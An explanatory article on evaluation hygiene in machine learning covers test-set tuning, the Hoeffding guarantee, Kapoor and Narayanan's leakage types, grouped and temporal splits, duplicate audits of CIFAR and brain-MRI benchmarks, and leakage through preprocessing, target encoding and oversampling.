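# Evaluation Hygiene in Machine Learning Research: Test-Set Tuning, Information Leakage, and Probability versus Likelihood

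## What a test score measures and why it can be too high

Evaluation in machine learning means estimating how well a trained model will do on new data. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets from examples during training. A model can do very well on its training examples and badly on everything else, so researchers hold some examples back, run the finished model on them and report the result as a test score. Several common mistakes make this estimate too high. Inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds the score a correct procedure would give.

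A benchmark is a test of this kind that many researchers share. It consists of a fixed collection of data, a task and a scoring rule. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), John Pavlus describes benchmarks as standardized tests for AI models. MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. MMLU, a benchmark for language models, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that technology executives quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

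The practice of testing a model on data kept out of its training goes back to the late 1950s. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) recounts that Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers, and Highleyman mailed the punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, possibly the first use of such a split, and got an error rate of about 60 percent. Chao Kong Chow then got 41.7 percent on the same split. Because both men tested on the same 10 writers, Chow's lower error rate could not have come from easier test characters.

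### Training, validation and test sets

The computer fits the model's parameters to the examples in the training set. A large enough model can fit almost anything. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. The network still fitted every training label, but it did no better than guessing on the test images. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold for new ones.

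A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher or a search program chooses instead of fitting it in training, such as the number of layers in a network or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, whole models or stopping points by comparing their scores. The researcher scores each candidate on the validation set, which is made up of examples outside the training set and reserved for this purpose.

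Suppose a researcher trains 50 models with 50 different learning rates and keeps the one with the best validation score. Some of the winner's lead is probably luck, because the researcher picked it for scoring high on those particular examples, so its validation score is likely to be somewhat too high. The researcher therefore reports the model's score on a test set, which holds examples that played no part in fitting or choosing the model and is used only to estimate the chosen model's performance. Some writers swap the names "validation set" and "test set", so a reader has to check how a paper used each set.

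When examples are scarce, a large held-out set leaves too few for training, while a small one gives a noisy score. Cross-validation is the usual compromise. The researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been tested on once. The estimate is the average of the five scores. Cross-validation can replace a validation set or a test set, but the same average can't be used for both. Once the researcher has used it to pick settings, the average for the chosen settings is too high for the same reason as the winner's validation score above.

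### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a program that answers "healthy" every time is 98 percent accurate but detects no cases of the disease.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose two sick patients have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The program that always answers "healthy" gives everyone the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5, no better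 than chance.

### The guarantee behind a test score

A test score is measured on a sample but used to support a claim about a population, all the cases where the model is supposed to work. For accuracy, we can state exactly how far the score on the sample can be from the score on the population.

Fix one model before anyone uses the test labels. Draw n test examples independently from the population, and for each write 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of these n numbers is the measured error rate, and its expected value is the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far such an average strays from its expected value. The probability that the two differ by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

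t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the test score lies within t of the true value. MNIST's test set has n = 10,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, and dividing by 2n = 20,000 and taking the square root gives t ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 test examples the margin is 4.3 points, and with 100 it is 13.6. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

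The formula does not depend on the model, so it holds for a network with billions of parameters as well as for a coin flip. Researchers can therefore trust a test score for a system whose workings they do not understand. Because the formula is so general, its margin is somewhat wider than necessary. For a model that is right about 95 percent of the time, the ordinary standard-error calculation on 10,000 examples gives a margin of about 0.4 points.

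The whole argument depends on two conditions. The independence condition is that the researcher chose the model independently of the test set. The population condition is that the test examples are independent draws from the population the claim is about.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* explains why Hoeffding's inequality requires a sample independent of the choice of model, which rules out the training set. For any one model there are unlucky samples on which its measured error is far from its true error. The inequality guarantees that these are rare, but they differ from model to model, and it does not identify them. If the choice of model depends on the sample, the procedure may always choose a model for which that sample is unlucky. This happens with the network trained on random labels, which has zero training error but a true error of 90 percent, the same as guessing among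 ten equally common classes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that comparing k models on one test set also weakens the guarantee, slowly if the researcher fixes all k beforehand and potentially much faster if earlier scores guide later choices.

### How errors break the conditions

Leakage means building a model with information that would not legitimately be available when it makes predictions. If the training set contains copies of test examples, the model depends on the test set and independence fails. Input variables can also leak information. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted hypertension from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. The population condition fails here because the test records contain information that a new, undiagnosed patient's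 record would lack.

Tuning on the test set also breaks independence, but it is harder to notice because no test example enters the training data. The researcher checks the test score, changes a setting, checks again and keeps whatever scored best. Hardt and Recht quote Duda and Hart, who called this "training on the testing data" in a 1973 textbook and observed that it often goes unnoticed until new samples arrive. Hardt and Recht also quote the advice of Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but add that in practice popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

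Even when a model has had no contact with the test set, an unrepresentative test set breaks the population condition. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The score could be a fair estimate for clear-cut cases but too high for the people a clinic would see. The source of the examples also affects what an MNIST score measures. Hardt and Recht report that in the original data, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the digits into new training and test sets, so an MNIST score estimates performance on that mixture of writers.

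A test score can also mislead when researchers draw broad conclusions from a narrow test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that people treat benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, as measures of general ability, though no finite, specific data set can measure it. Hardt accepts much of the criticism but points out that model rankings carry over to other data sets better than scores do. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but accuracies do not carry over even between similar data sets. An image benchmark can thus be decent evidence that one method beats another but weak evidence of how often either will be right elsewhere. Hardt does not make the same claim about rankings for language models, whose makers may have trained them on material close to the test.

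Collecting more test examples helps with only some of these errors. Scores on a larger test set vary less by chance, so tuning on it inflates the score less. If the model uses an illegitimate input or the sample is biased, a larger test set only narrows the margin of error around the wrong value.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Their definition is broad and includes sampling bias, which earlier writers did not count. The right-hand column relates each type to the two conditions above.

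| Type of leakage | What goes wrong | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher tests on the training examples | Independence |
| Joint preprocessing | The researcher fills in missing values or generates extra examples before splitting the data | Independence |
| Joint feature selection | The researcher picks input variables using all the data, test examples included | Independence |
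| Duplicates | The same example sits in both sets | Independence |
| Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the answer, as with the hypertension drugs | Population |
| Temporal leakage | A model meant to forecast trains on data from later than some test cases | Population |
| Dependent samples | One patient's images fall in both sets, though the claim concerns new patients | Both |
| Sampling bias | The test set omits hard cases, or comes from one place while the claim covers others | Population |

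Misreading a statistical quantity is a different kind of error, because the number is right and the conclusion is wrong. The program that always answers "healthy" really is 98 percent accurate, but it is a mistake to infer that it detects disease. The guarantee is open to a subtler misreading. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of the test sets one could draw would give a score within 1.4 points of the model's true accuracy. This is a property of the procedure, and it does not imply that this model's true accuracy has a 95 percent probability of lying within 1.4 points of the score just obtained. That claim would also require a prior probability. Confusing likelihood with probability is a similar error. Researchers cannot catch these mistakes by splitting or guarding their data better.

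### How often researchers find leakage

The best-known count comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article, which reports leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reached 648 papers in 30 fields in its May 2024 update.

Kapoor and Narayanan mostly relied on other researchers' audits of these papers. They looked for publications in which researchers had documented errors within their own field, 22 of them for the article and 41 for the 2024 list, and added up the affected papers. They present the total as a lower bound because different fields use different words for the same mistakes, which made a systematic search difficult. The true number is probably higher, since most of the reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code, which can contain further errors.

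The list's total of 648 faulty papers is a lower bound, and it cannot be used to estimate the share of papers that are faulty. Only 20 of the 41 reviews state how many papers the reviewers examined. Among those 20, the share with errors ranges from 15 percent in a neuroimaging review (18 of 122) to 100 percent in a satellite imaging review (17 of 17). The other 21 give only the number of faulty papers, and seven of them concern a single paper each. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648, nearly a quarter. The list also collects only reports of failure, so it would leave out a field whose reviewers had found nothing wrong.

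The count also depends on which papers are judged to qualify. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) counted 329 papers from 20 reviews in the article's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. That total included all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review. The 2024 list has 16 of the 62 and 22 of the 30.

Nearly all of this concerns "ML-based science", meaning papers in fields such as medicine or political science that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. The totals exclude research on machine learning methods, so they can't be applied to papers that propose a new algorithm and test it on a benchmark. The claim of a paper on Princeton University's list may still be true. The list treats inclusion as a sign that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds only in narrower circumstances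 than the paper asserted.

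## Splitting the data into training and test sets

Researchers can prevent several of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage before they train anything, by dividing the data with care. The decisions go in this order:

1. State the population the claim is about.
2. Find the unit of independence, the smallest thing that counts as a separate draw from that population.
3. Find the duplicates, and keep one copy of each.
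4. Split by unit or by time.

For a claim about new patients, the unit for splitting the data is the patient, because two scans of one person have more in common than scans of two people. For speech the unit is usually the speaker, for text passages the source document, and for sales records perhaps the day.

A random split by example is right when every example is its own unit and nothing relevant to the claim changes over time. If several examples share a unit, researchers use a grouped split, which puts all of a unit's examples in either the training set or the test set. Bledsoe's split by writer was an early grouped split. If the claim is about the future, researchers use a temporal split, which trains on earlier data and tests on later data. A purged split is a temporal split that also drops training examples that overlap the test period.

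| Claim | Suitable split |
|---|---|
| The model works on new patients at this hospital | By patient |
| It works at other hospitals | By hospital |
| It predicts next month's prices | By time, with purging |
| It will recognize future recordings of its current users | By time, within each user |
| It works on new examples, and each example is its own unit | At random |

### Ten scans from each patient

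Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, ten from each of 100 patients, and a researcher randomly assigns 80 percent of the scans to the training set and 20 percent to the test set. For any scan in the test set, each of the same patient's nine other scans has about a 20 percent chance of being in the test set too. The training set lacks that patient only if all nine are in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. The probability that even one of the 100 patients is missing from the training set is about 100 × 0.2¹⁰, or one in 100,000.

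Drawing scans at random puts scans of the same patients in both sets, so the test measures how well the model performs on patients it was trained on. If all of a patient's scans carry the same diagnosis, the model can score well by recognizing the shape of the skull and repeating the diagnosis, which doesn't help with a new patient. Drawing patients at random instead, 80 for training and 20 for testing, avoids this problem and still gives sets of 800 and 200 scans.

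Leakage inflates scores more when the related examples are more alike. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies a benchmark with photographs of both eyes of each patient. Under a random 80/20 split, about 80 percent of test eyes would have their partner in the training set. When models from both kinds of split were scored on the same test eyes, exposure to the partner eye added 0.012 to the average AUC. Neighboring slices of one brain scan are far more alike than a patient's two eyes. The paper cites a 2021 study by Yağış and colleagues in which splitting by slice inflated accuracy by 29 to 55 percent on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's data.

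### Six people in a gesture benchmark

In 2021 Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi published a system that lets a rescue drone recognize ten gestures with over 99 percent accuracy. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, argues that this figure does not measure how well the system works on strangers, whose gestures a rescue drone has to recognize. The data came from six people, and Liu and Szirányi split it 90/10 at random. If the six contributed similar amounts of footage, the test set was too small to hold all of even one person's footage. A random draw of video frames would put all six people in both sets and divide frames recorded a fraction of a second apart between them.

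Varga infers from the published description that the data were split frame by frame, which is the most plausible reading. The other evidence is weaker. Varga finds it suspicious that test accuracy was slightly higher than training accuracy, but this can also happen when a training method handicaps the model only during training. Varga also gave the learning curves to three language models, and the outputs of all three flagged possible leakage, but the prompt had asked them to look for it.

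Varga did not retrain the system, so its score on a new person is unknown. The natural test would be to train on five of the six people, test on the sixth, and repeat until each person has been held out once. Even that would give only a rough estimate, because six people are a tiny sample of those who might need rescuing. HaGRID, a newer gesture benchmark with about a million images, assigns each person to only one of its training, validation and test sets.

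### Duplicates across the split

Comparing files byte by byte finds only some duplicates. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) shows two Android apps whose files differ but whose images, which are the classifier's input, match in every pixel. One is in the benchmark's training set and the other is in its test set. Researchers therefore also compare content, counting two examples as a match when their similarity score passes a threshold. In the same paper, if A matches B and B matches C, all three form one group, and the deduplicated data includes only one of them.

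The best-known case concerns CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative, CIFAR-100. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a neural network to find the most similar training image for every test image, then judged the closest pairs by eye. Of the 10,000 test images in each benchmark, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. Most were near-duplicates, made from the same photograph with a change of color, position or scale. The often-quoted totals of 3.25 and 10 percent also count duplicates within the test set. ResNet-110, a standard image network, misclassified 26.1 percent of all CIFAR-100 test images but only 2.9 percent of those with duplicates.

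Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images and retested six networks. Error rates rose by an average of about 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. The "between 9% and 14%" in their abstract is the relative rise in the error rate, not the number of percentage points of accuracy lost.

The replacement images seem to have been harder than the duplicates they replaced, so duplication probably does not explain the whole rise in errors. ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the CIFAR-10 duplicates, so its roughly 526 errors were all on other images. On the repaired test set it made about 577 errors, so it must have misclassified at least 51 of the 325 replacements, or 16 percent, which is three times its usual error rate.

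The manual search also missed some duplicates. *Watertight Data Splits* (Whitton, 2025) found more in the repaired test sets, bringing the known total for CIFAR-10 to 482.

We can calculate how much duplicates add to a score. Let λ be the share of test examples with a copy in the training set, a_L the accuracy on those examples and a_C the accuracy on the rest. The full score is λa_L + (1 − λ)a_C, so it exceeds the score on the rest by

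λ(a_L − a_C).

For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the effect is 0.089 × (97.1 − 71.6), or about 2.3 points. The effect is small if few examples leak or if the model does no better on them than on the others. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) found duplicates of 5.8 percent of the test images in an underwater benchmark, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 points without them.

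Leakage can also lower a test score. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found copies of 789 ImageNet validation images in the training set, but 778 of the copies had a different label there. A network that had memorized the training label got these images wrong. Without the 789 images, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 80.4 to 81.2 percent.

### The audit of brain-tumor scans

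Published classifiers of brain tumors often report accuracies above 98 percent on a few public collections of MRI images. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited the three most widely used collections in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. They shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels and counted two images as duplicates if their correlation was at least 0.98. On a collection of chest X-rays that contained no duplicates, this method flagged none of the test images, while a common alternative that compares short numerical fingerprints of images flagged 93 percent.

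In the most widely used collection, known as Nickparvar after its compiler, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8 percent) had a near-twin in the training set. In the second, SARTAJ, 259 of the 394 test images (65.7 percent) did, including 88 exact copies. Some researchers train on Nickparvar and use SARTAJ as an independent check, but 83 percent of SARTAJ's images are also in Nickparvar.

Neither collection lists its patients. Vangala and colleagues recovered some identities by matching images to an earlier release on the data-sharing site figshare, which holds 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They could trace only 201 of Nickparvar's 1,600 test images this way. Of those, 192 (95.5 percent) had another slice of the same patient in the training set. The share among the other 1,399 is unknown.

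To measure how the duplicates affected test scores, the team trained nine kinds of network on Nickparvar's training set, three times each, and tested them with and without the 460 duplicated images in the test set. Removing the duplicates raised balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class, by an average of 0.009. For networks that scored above 0.9, it changed by at most 0.003.

The networks did no better on the duplicated images than on the rest, as measured by the formula above. Vangala and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The duplicated images may be slightly harder. Twelve passes through the training data, with the images randomly changed each time, may be too few to memorize individual scans. Or the task may be so easy that memorizing doesn't help.

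The third explanation fits another of their findings. All of Nickparvar's healthy scans came from one source and its tumor scans from others. A simple classifier given only file properties, such as file size and image dimensions, distinguished tumor scans from healthy ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The nine networks scored between 0.830 and 0.989 on the same task. They were not given the file properties, but the pixels may also carry traces of the source. A network could therefore score well by learning where a scan came from. Deduplication or a split by patient would not reveal this. Detecting it would require a test set in which healthy and tumor scans come from the same source.

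The comparison is also limited because the 1,140 images left after deduplication were not a clean test set. Many of them probably came from patients who also had images in the training set. If this overlap raises the score on both the duplicates and the remaining images, removing the duplicates will not lower it.

A month later, Li and Oluwadare (2026) measured the effect of patient overlap in a follow-up, *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*. They used the same 3,064 figshare slices, in which they found no exact duplicates. They trained four networks with five-fold cross-validation, once with each patient confined to one fold and once with slices assigned at random. The folds matched in size and in the number of each tumor type. Balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher with random assignment. For ResNet-50 it was 98.2 percent against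 93.9, so the random split understated the error rate by more than two thirds.

The cause of this gain is less certain than its size. Li and Oluwadare also kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices with other slices from the test patients. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 5.9 points across four comparisons, and only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from the same patient also share a scanner and a tumor location, so the experiment could not show which of these factors was responsible. This matters little when choosing a split, because a new patient's scan would share none of them with the training data.

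### Splitting by time

In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026) measured temporal leakage using 49,799 news articles, from which models predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next trading day. For the chronological split, they trained on articles from before April 2025 and tested on articles from June 2025 onward. The random splits had training and test sets of the same sizes. Scores are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

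A random forest, which combines many decision trees, used a numerical summary of each headline and scored 0.178 on random splits but 0.033 on the chronological split. A simpler method, logistic regression on features from the finance language model FinBERT, scored 0.068 and 0.060. A researcher who trusted the random splits would have picked the random forest, which was worse at forecasting.

Xue and colleagues name near-duplicate articles, overlapping periods of returns and memorized market conditions as sources of the gap. Part of the gap may not be leakage in the narrow sense, because markets change and a model trained on spring news could do worse in summer even without any overlap. The chronological score is the relevant one for a claim about forecasting in either case.

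The gap in AUC between random and time-based splits is often small. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) puts it at 0.023 on average for data with real timestamps, and near zero where the data do not drift. The gap can also depend on the test day. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, random splits added about 0.014 AUC compared with one test day and less than 0.001 compared with another.

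A chronological split can still leak information at the boundary. Suppose each label records whether a price is higher five days later, and the test period starts on day 101. The label of a training example from day 98 depends on the price on day 103, which is in the test period. Purging removes the training examples from days 96 to 100, whose labels all depend on prices in the test period. In cross-validation, training data can also come after the test period. Researchers may then also drop the training examples just after the test period, a gap called an embargo, because the effects of events in the test period can linger.

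Inputs can also cross the boundary between the training and test sets. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, warns about sliding windows, in which each example summarizes a stretch of recent measurements. A window that starts before the boundary and ends after it puts the same measurements in both sets. Leaving a gap between the sets at least as long as the window prevents this.

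### What strict splits cost

Strict splits leave less data because purging and deduplication discard examples, sometimes most of them. After Vangala and colleagues removed every SARTAJ image that overlapped with the Nickparvar dataset, 559 of 3,264 images remained.

Splitting by patient also makes the estimates noisier. In the example with 100 patients, the test set has 200 scans from 20 patients. For 200 independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 9.6 points. But if a model tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test set gives little more information than 20 independent examples, for which the margin is 30 points. A random split by scan seems to avoid this problem only because it measures performance on patients who are also in the training set. Grouped cross-validation helps because it uses every patient for testing in turn.

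In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tracked lines of code in 120 software projects to find which features predict a line's removal. The first analysis treated about 350,000 lines as independent. When Gurov accounted for the similarity between lines from the same project, the confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and nine of the fifteen effects were no longer significant.

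The result of a temporal split can depend heavily on the cutoff. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested an attack detector on eight such splits. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 and averaged 0.88. The study's original single split had given 0.80. Where the data allow it, researchers should use several cutoffs and report the range of results.

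### Claims about known individuals

Some models will only be used on individuals who are in their training data. A split by individual is the wrong test for these models, because it measures performance on new individuals. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 scans wants to label its archive. A doctor labels 800 scans chosen at random, and a model labels the other 200. A random split by scan is right here, because the model only has to label those 200 scans, and nearly all of them come from patients who also have scans among the 800.

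If the hospital instead wants to read future scans of the same 100 patients, the test set should contain each patient's later scans. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) splits records of daily behavior this way, by time within each person or household, and leaves a gap between the training and test periods.

The strictest split is not always the right one. Gurov tested one model of code removal under several splits, measuring the share of pairs of lines that it ranked correctly by risk. The model scored 0.83 when lines from the same file were kept on the same side of the split, and about 0.75 when lines added in the same change were. Training on the past and testing on the following half-year gave 0.72. Keeping whole projects apart gave the lowest score, but Gurov points out that this measures how the model would do on projects outside its training data. A tool for programmers in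 the existing 120 projects would be used on new lines in those projects, so Gurov recommends training on earlier lines and testing on later ones from the same projects.

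## Preparing data and features without using test information

A good split does not protect the test set if the researcher has already used all the data to prepare the inputs. Preparation can mean rescaling columns, filling in missing values, discarding weak features (input variables) or turning categories into numbers. Most of these steps use values calculated from the data, such as a column's average, and any step that does so is part of the model. The researcher must calculate those values from the training set alone and then apply the step unchanged to the validation and test sets. A step that needs no such values, like converting pounds to kilograms, can safely come before the split.

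In cross-validation, the researcher fits every step again for each fold, without the examples in that fold:

```
set aside the test set
for each fold of the training set:
    held_out = this fold
    fit_part = all the other folds
    prep     = fit_preparation(fit_part)    # means, medians, chosen features, encodings
    rows     = oversample(prep(fit_part))   # never the held-out rows
    model    = train(rows)
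    record score(model, prep(held_out))
average the recorded scores
```

To build the final model, the researcher runs the same steps once on the whole training set. The table shows what goes wrong when each step comes before the split.

| Step | What it calculates | What crosses the split if it comes too early |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Each column's mean and standard deviation | Test inputs shift both numbers |
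| Imputation (filling in missing values) | A typical value for each column, such as the median | Test inputs shift the filled-in values |
| Feature selection | Which features go with the labels | Test labels affect the choice of features |
| Target encoding | The average label in each category | Test labels become part of the inputs |
| Oversampling | Extra examples of a rare class, made from existing ones | Copies or blends of test examples enter the training set |

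Researchers often prepare data before splitting them, even in papers published in prominent journals. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, checked 20 papers that appeared in *Science* between January 2017 and July 2018 and used held-out data to evaluate a predictive model. In at least seven, the researchers seem to have run some preparation step on the whole data set first. The user guide for LIBSVM, a widely used package, encouraged this mistake by recommending that users scale all the data before splitting them. Other tools, such as the pipeline module of the Python library scikit-learn, automatically refit each step inside each fold.

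### Choosing features on all the data

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman demonstrate the danger of selecting features before cross-validation. They simulate 50 examples, split evenly between two classes, with 5,000 random features unrelated to the class, so any classifier's true error rate is 50 percent. They select the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the labels across all 50 examples. Then they use those features to cross-validate a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each example the label of the most similar training example. Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validated error is 3 percent.

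The error is so low because random features usually have some correlation with the labels in a small sample. With 50 examples, these chance correlations are typically about 1/√50, or 0.14, in magnitude. Among 5,000 features, the top 100 will have correlations above roughly 0.29 by chance. At that level, the averages of the two classes differ by about 0.6 standard deviations. One such feature predicts the class poorly, but 100 of them together separate the classes well.

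The chance correlation extends across all 50 examples, including those that cross-validation later holds out. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman drew ten examples at random, as in a cross-validation fold, and found that the chosen features had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels of those ten. When they chose the features using only the other 40 examples, the average correlation in the held-out ten was about zero, so the features could not help a classifier predict those labels.

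Cross-validation, done correctly, can give the right error on average even on data with few examples and many random features. A scientist had suggested that it must fail on such data, because the feature that best splits the full data set should also split each part of it well, making the cross-validated error too low. A test of this objection used 20 examples, 500 random features, and a classifier that picks one feature and one cutoff. The average cross-validated error was about 50 percent, the correct value, because the classifier had to find its feature and cutoff again for each fold. Single runs varied considerably around that average.

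The best-known real case comes from cancer research. Around 2000, researchers were measuring thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples, and some reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumors with very few errors. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) reanalyzed two public data sets behind such reports, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukemia samples and 7,129 genes.

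Selecting genes using all the samples gave three-gene classifiers a cross-validated error of 6.5 percent on the colon data and zero on the leukemia data, matching the published figures. Repeating the selection inside each fold gave an error of about 15 percent on the colon data, for classifiers with more than seven genes, and about 5 percent on the leukemia data.

Ambroise and McLachlan also shuffled the colon labels at random 20 times, which destroyed any real link between genes and disease. A classifier using 128 genes still had an average error close to zero when the genes were selected outside the folds. Selecting them inside the folds gave estimates between 40 and 45 percent, close to the 46 percent error expected from random guesses that match the proportion of tumors (40 of the 62 samples). Any researcher can shuffle labels in this way to check for leakage, which is present if the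 procedure still scores well.

The size of the bias depends on how hard the problem is. Some of the colon samples had doubtful labels, and when Ambroise and McLachlan removed six of them, the estimated bias almost disappeared. They found this unsurprising, because when all the cases are easy, a classifier has a low true error whichever genes it uses.

Selecting genes inside the folds usually gives a different list each time, often with only a few genes in common. These differences don't invalidate the cross-validated error, because it is an estimate for the whole procedure, including selection, rather than for any single list. The researcher then runs that procedure on all the training data to get the final list.

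### Target encoding

Many models need numbers as inputs, so a category such as a postal code has to become a number. Target encoding replaces each category with the average label of the rows in it. If 30 percent of the customers in one postal code canceled their contracts, every customer there gets the value 0.30.

Suppose a researcher encodes a category as the average label of its c rows before splitting the data, and one of those rows ends up in the test set. That row's label then has a weight of 1/c in its encoding. If c = 4 and the training labels are 1, 0 and 0, the encoding is 2/4 = 0.5 when the test label is 1 and 1/4 = 0.25 when it is 0. The average of the training labels alone is 1/3 in both cases, so it does not depend on the test label.

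In small categories, this is enough to make a feature unrelated to the labels look excellent. Suppose each category has two rows, and each row is labeled 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. A row labeled 1 has an encoding of 0.5 or 1, depending on its partner, and a row labeled 0 has an encoding of 0 or 0.5. The row labeled 1 ranks higher unless both encodings are 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Counting each tie as half, the feature's AUC is 0.75 + 0.25/2 = 0.875.

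Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect in full models by adding a meaningless category to eight data sets. With about two rows per category, early encoding raised the AUC of logistic regression by 5.87 points, where a point is 0.01. The gain fell to 2.87 points with five rows per category, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with fifty. These gains are smaller than in the example above, partly because the models also had useful features and partly because Sharma smoothed the encodings by pulling them toward the overall average.

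Computing the averages from training labels alone keeps test labels out, but each training row's label still contributes to its own encoding. *CatBoost* (2017), the paper on a program of that name, illustrates the problem with a feature whose values are all unique, like a customer number, and assumes that each value has a 50 percent chance of either label. Each training row's encoding then depends on no label but its own, so the model can fit the training set perfectly. A new row has an unseen value and gets a default encoding, which doesn't help predict its label. This mistake makes the model worse without inflating its test score, and a clean test set reveals the poor performance.

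Replacing a category with its average label can leak a row's label even when that label is left out of the average. Suppose all ten rows of a training set belong to one category and five are positive. The average is then 4/9 for each positive row and 5/9 for each negative row, so the encoding identifies every training label.

The usual remedy is out-of-fold encoding, which *TabPrep* (2026), a paper on automatic feature preparation, uses for features with many categories. It divides the training set into folds and encodes each row's category as that category's average label in the other folds. Labels can still leak through the default value used for categories that do not occur in the other folds. *TabDAG* (2026) points out that if this default is the average label of all training rows, it includes the row's own label.

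### Oversampling before the split

When one class is rare, a model may neglect it. Oversampling adds examples of that class, either by copying existing ones or by making synthetic ones. SMOTE, a popular method, places each synthetic example at a random point between a rare-class example and one of its nearest neighbors in the same class. If researchers oversample before splitting the data, some synthetic training examples are built from test examples. Synthetic examples also end up in the test set, close to the training examples they came from.

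Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, examined 24 studies that predicted preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. All used the same public collection of 300 recordings, 262 from pregnancies that went to term and 38 from preterm ones. Many reported near-perfect results. Vandewiele and colleagues concluded that eleven studies had probably oversampled before splitting the data, and reimplemented those studies' methods.

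Balancing the two classes in this collection takes 224 synthetic preterm recordings, about six for every real one. If the data were then split at random, about 85 percent of the preterm recordings in the test set would be synthetic, and nearly all of those would have closely related recordings in the training set.

The recordings seem to contain only a weak signal. The best single features had AUCs between about 0.6 and 0.7. Only three of the 24 studies had a sound evaluation, and their results were modest. One reached an accuracy of 0.89 on a subset where always predicting "term" would give 0.86. According to the survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), the near-perfect scores fell sharply when Vandewiele and colleagues split the data first.

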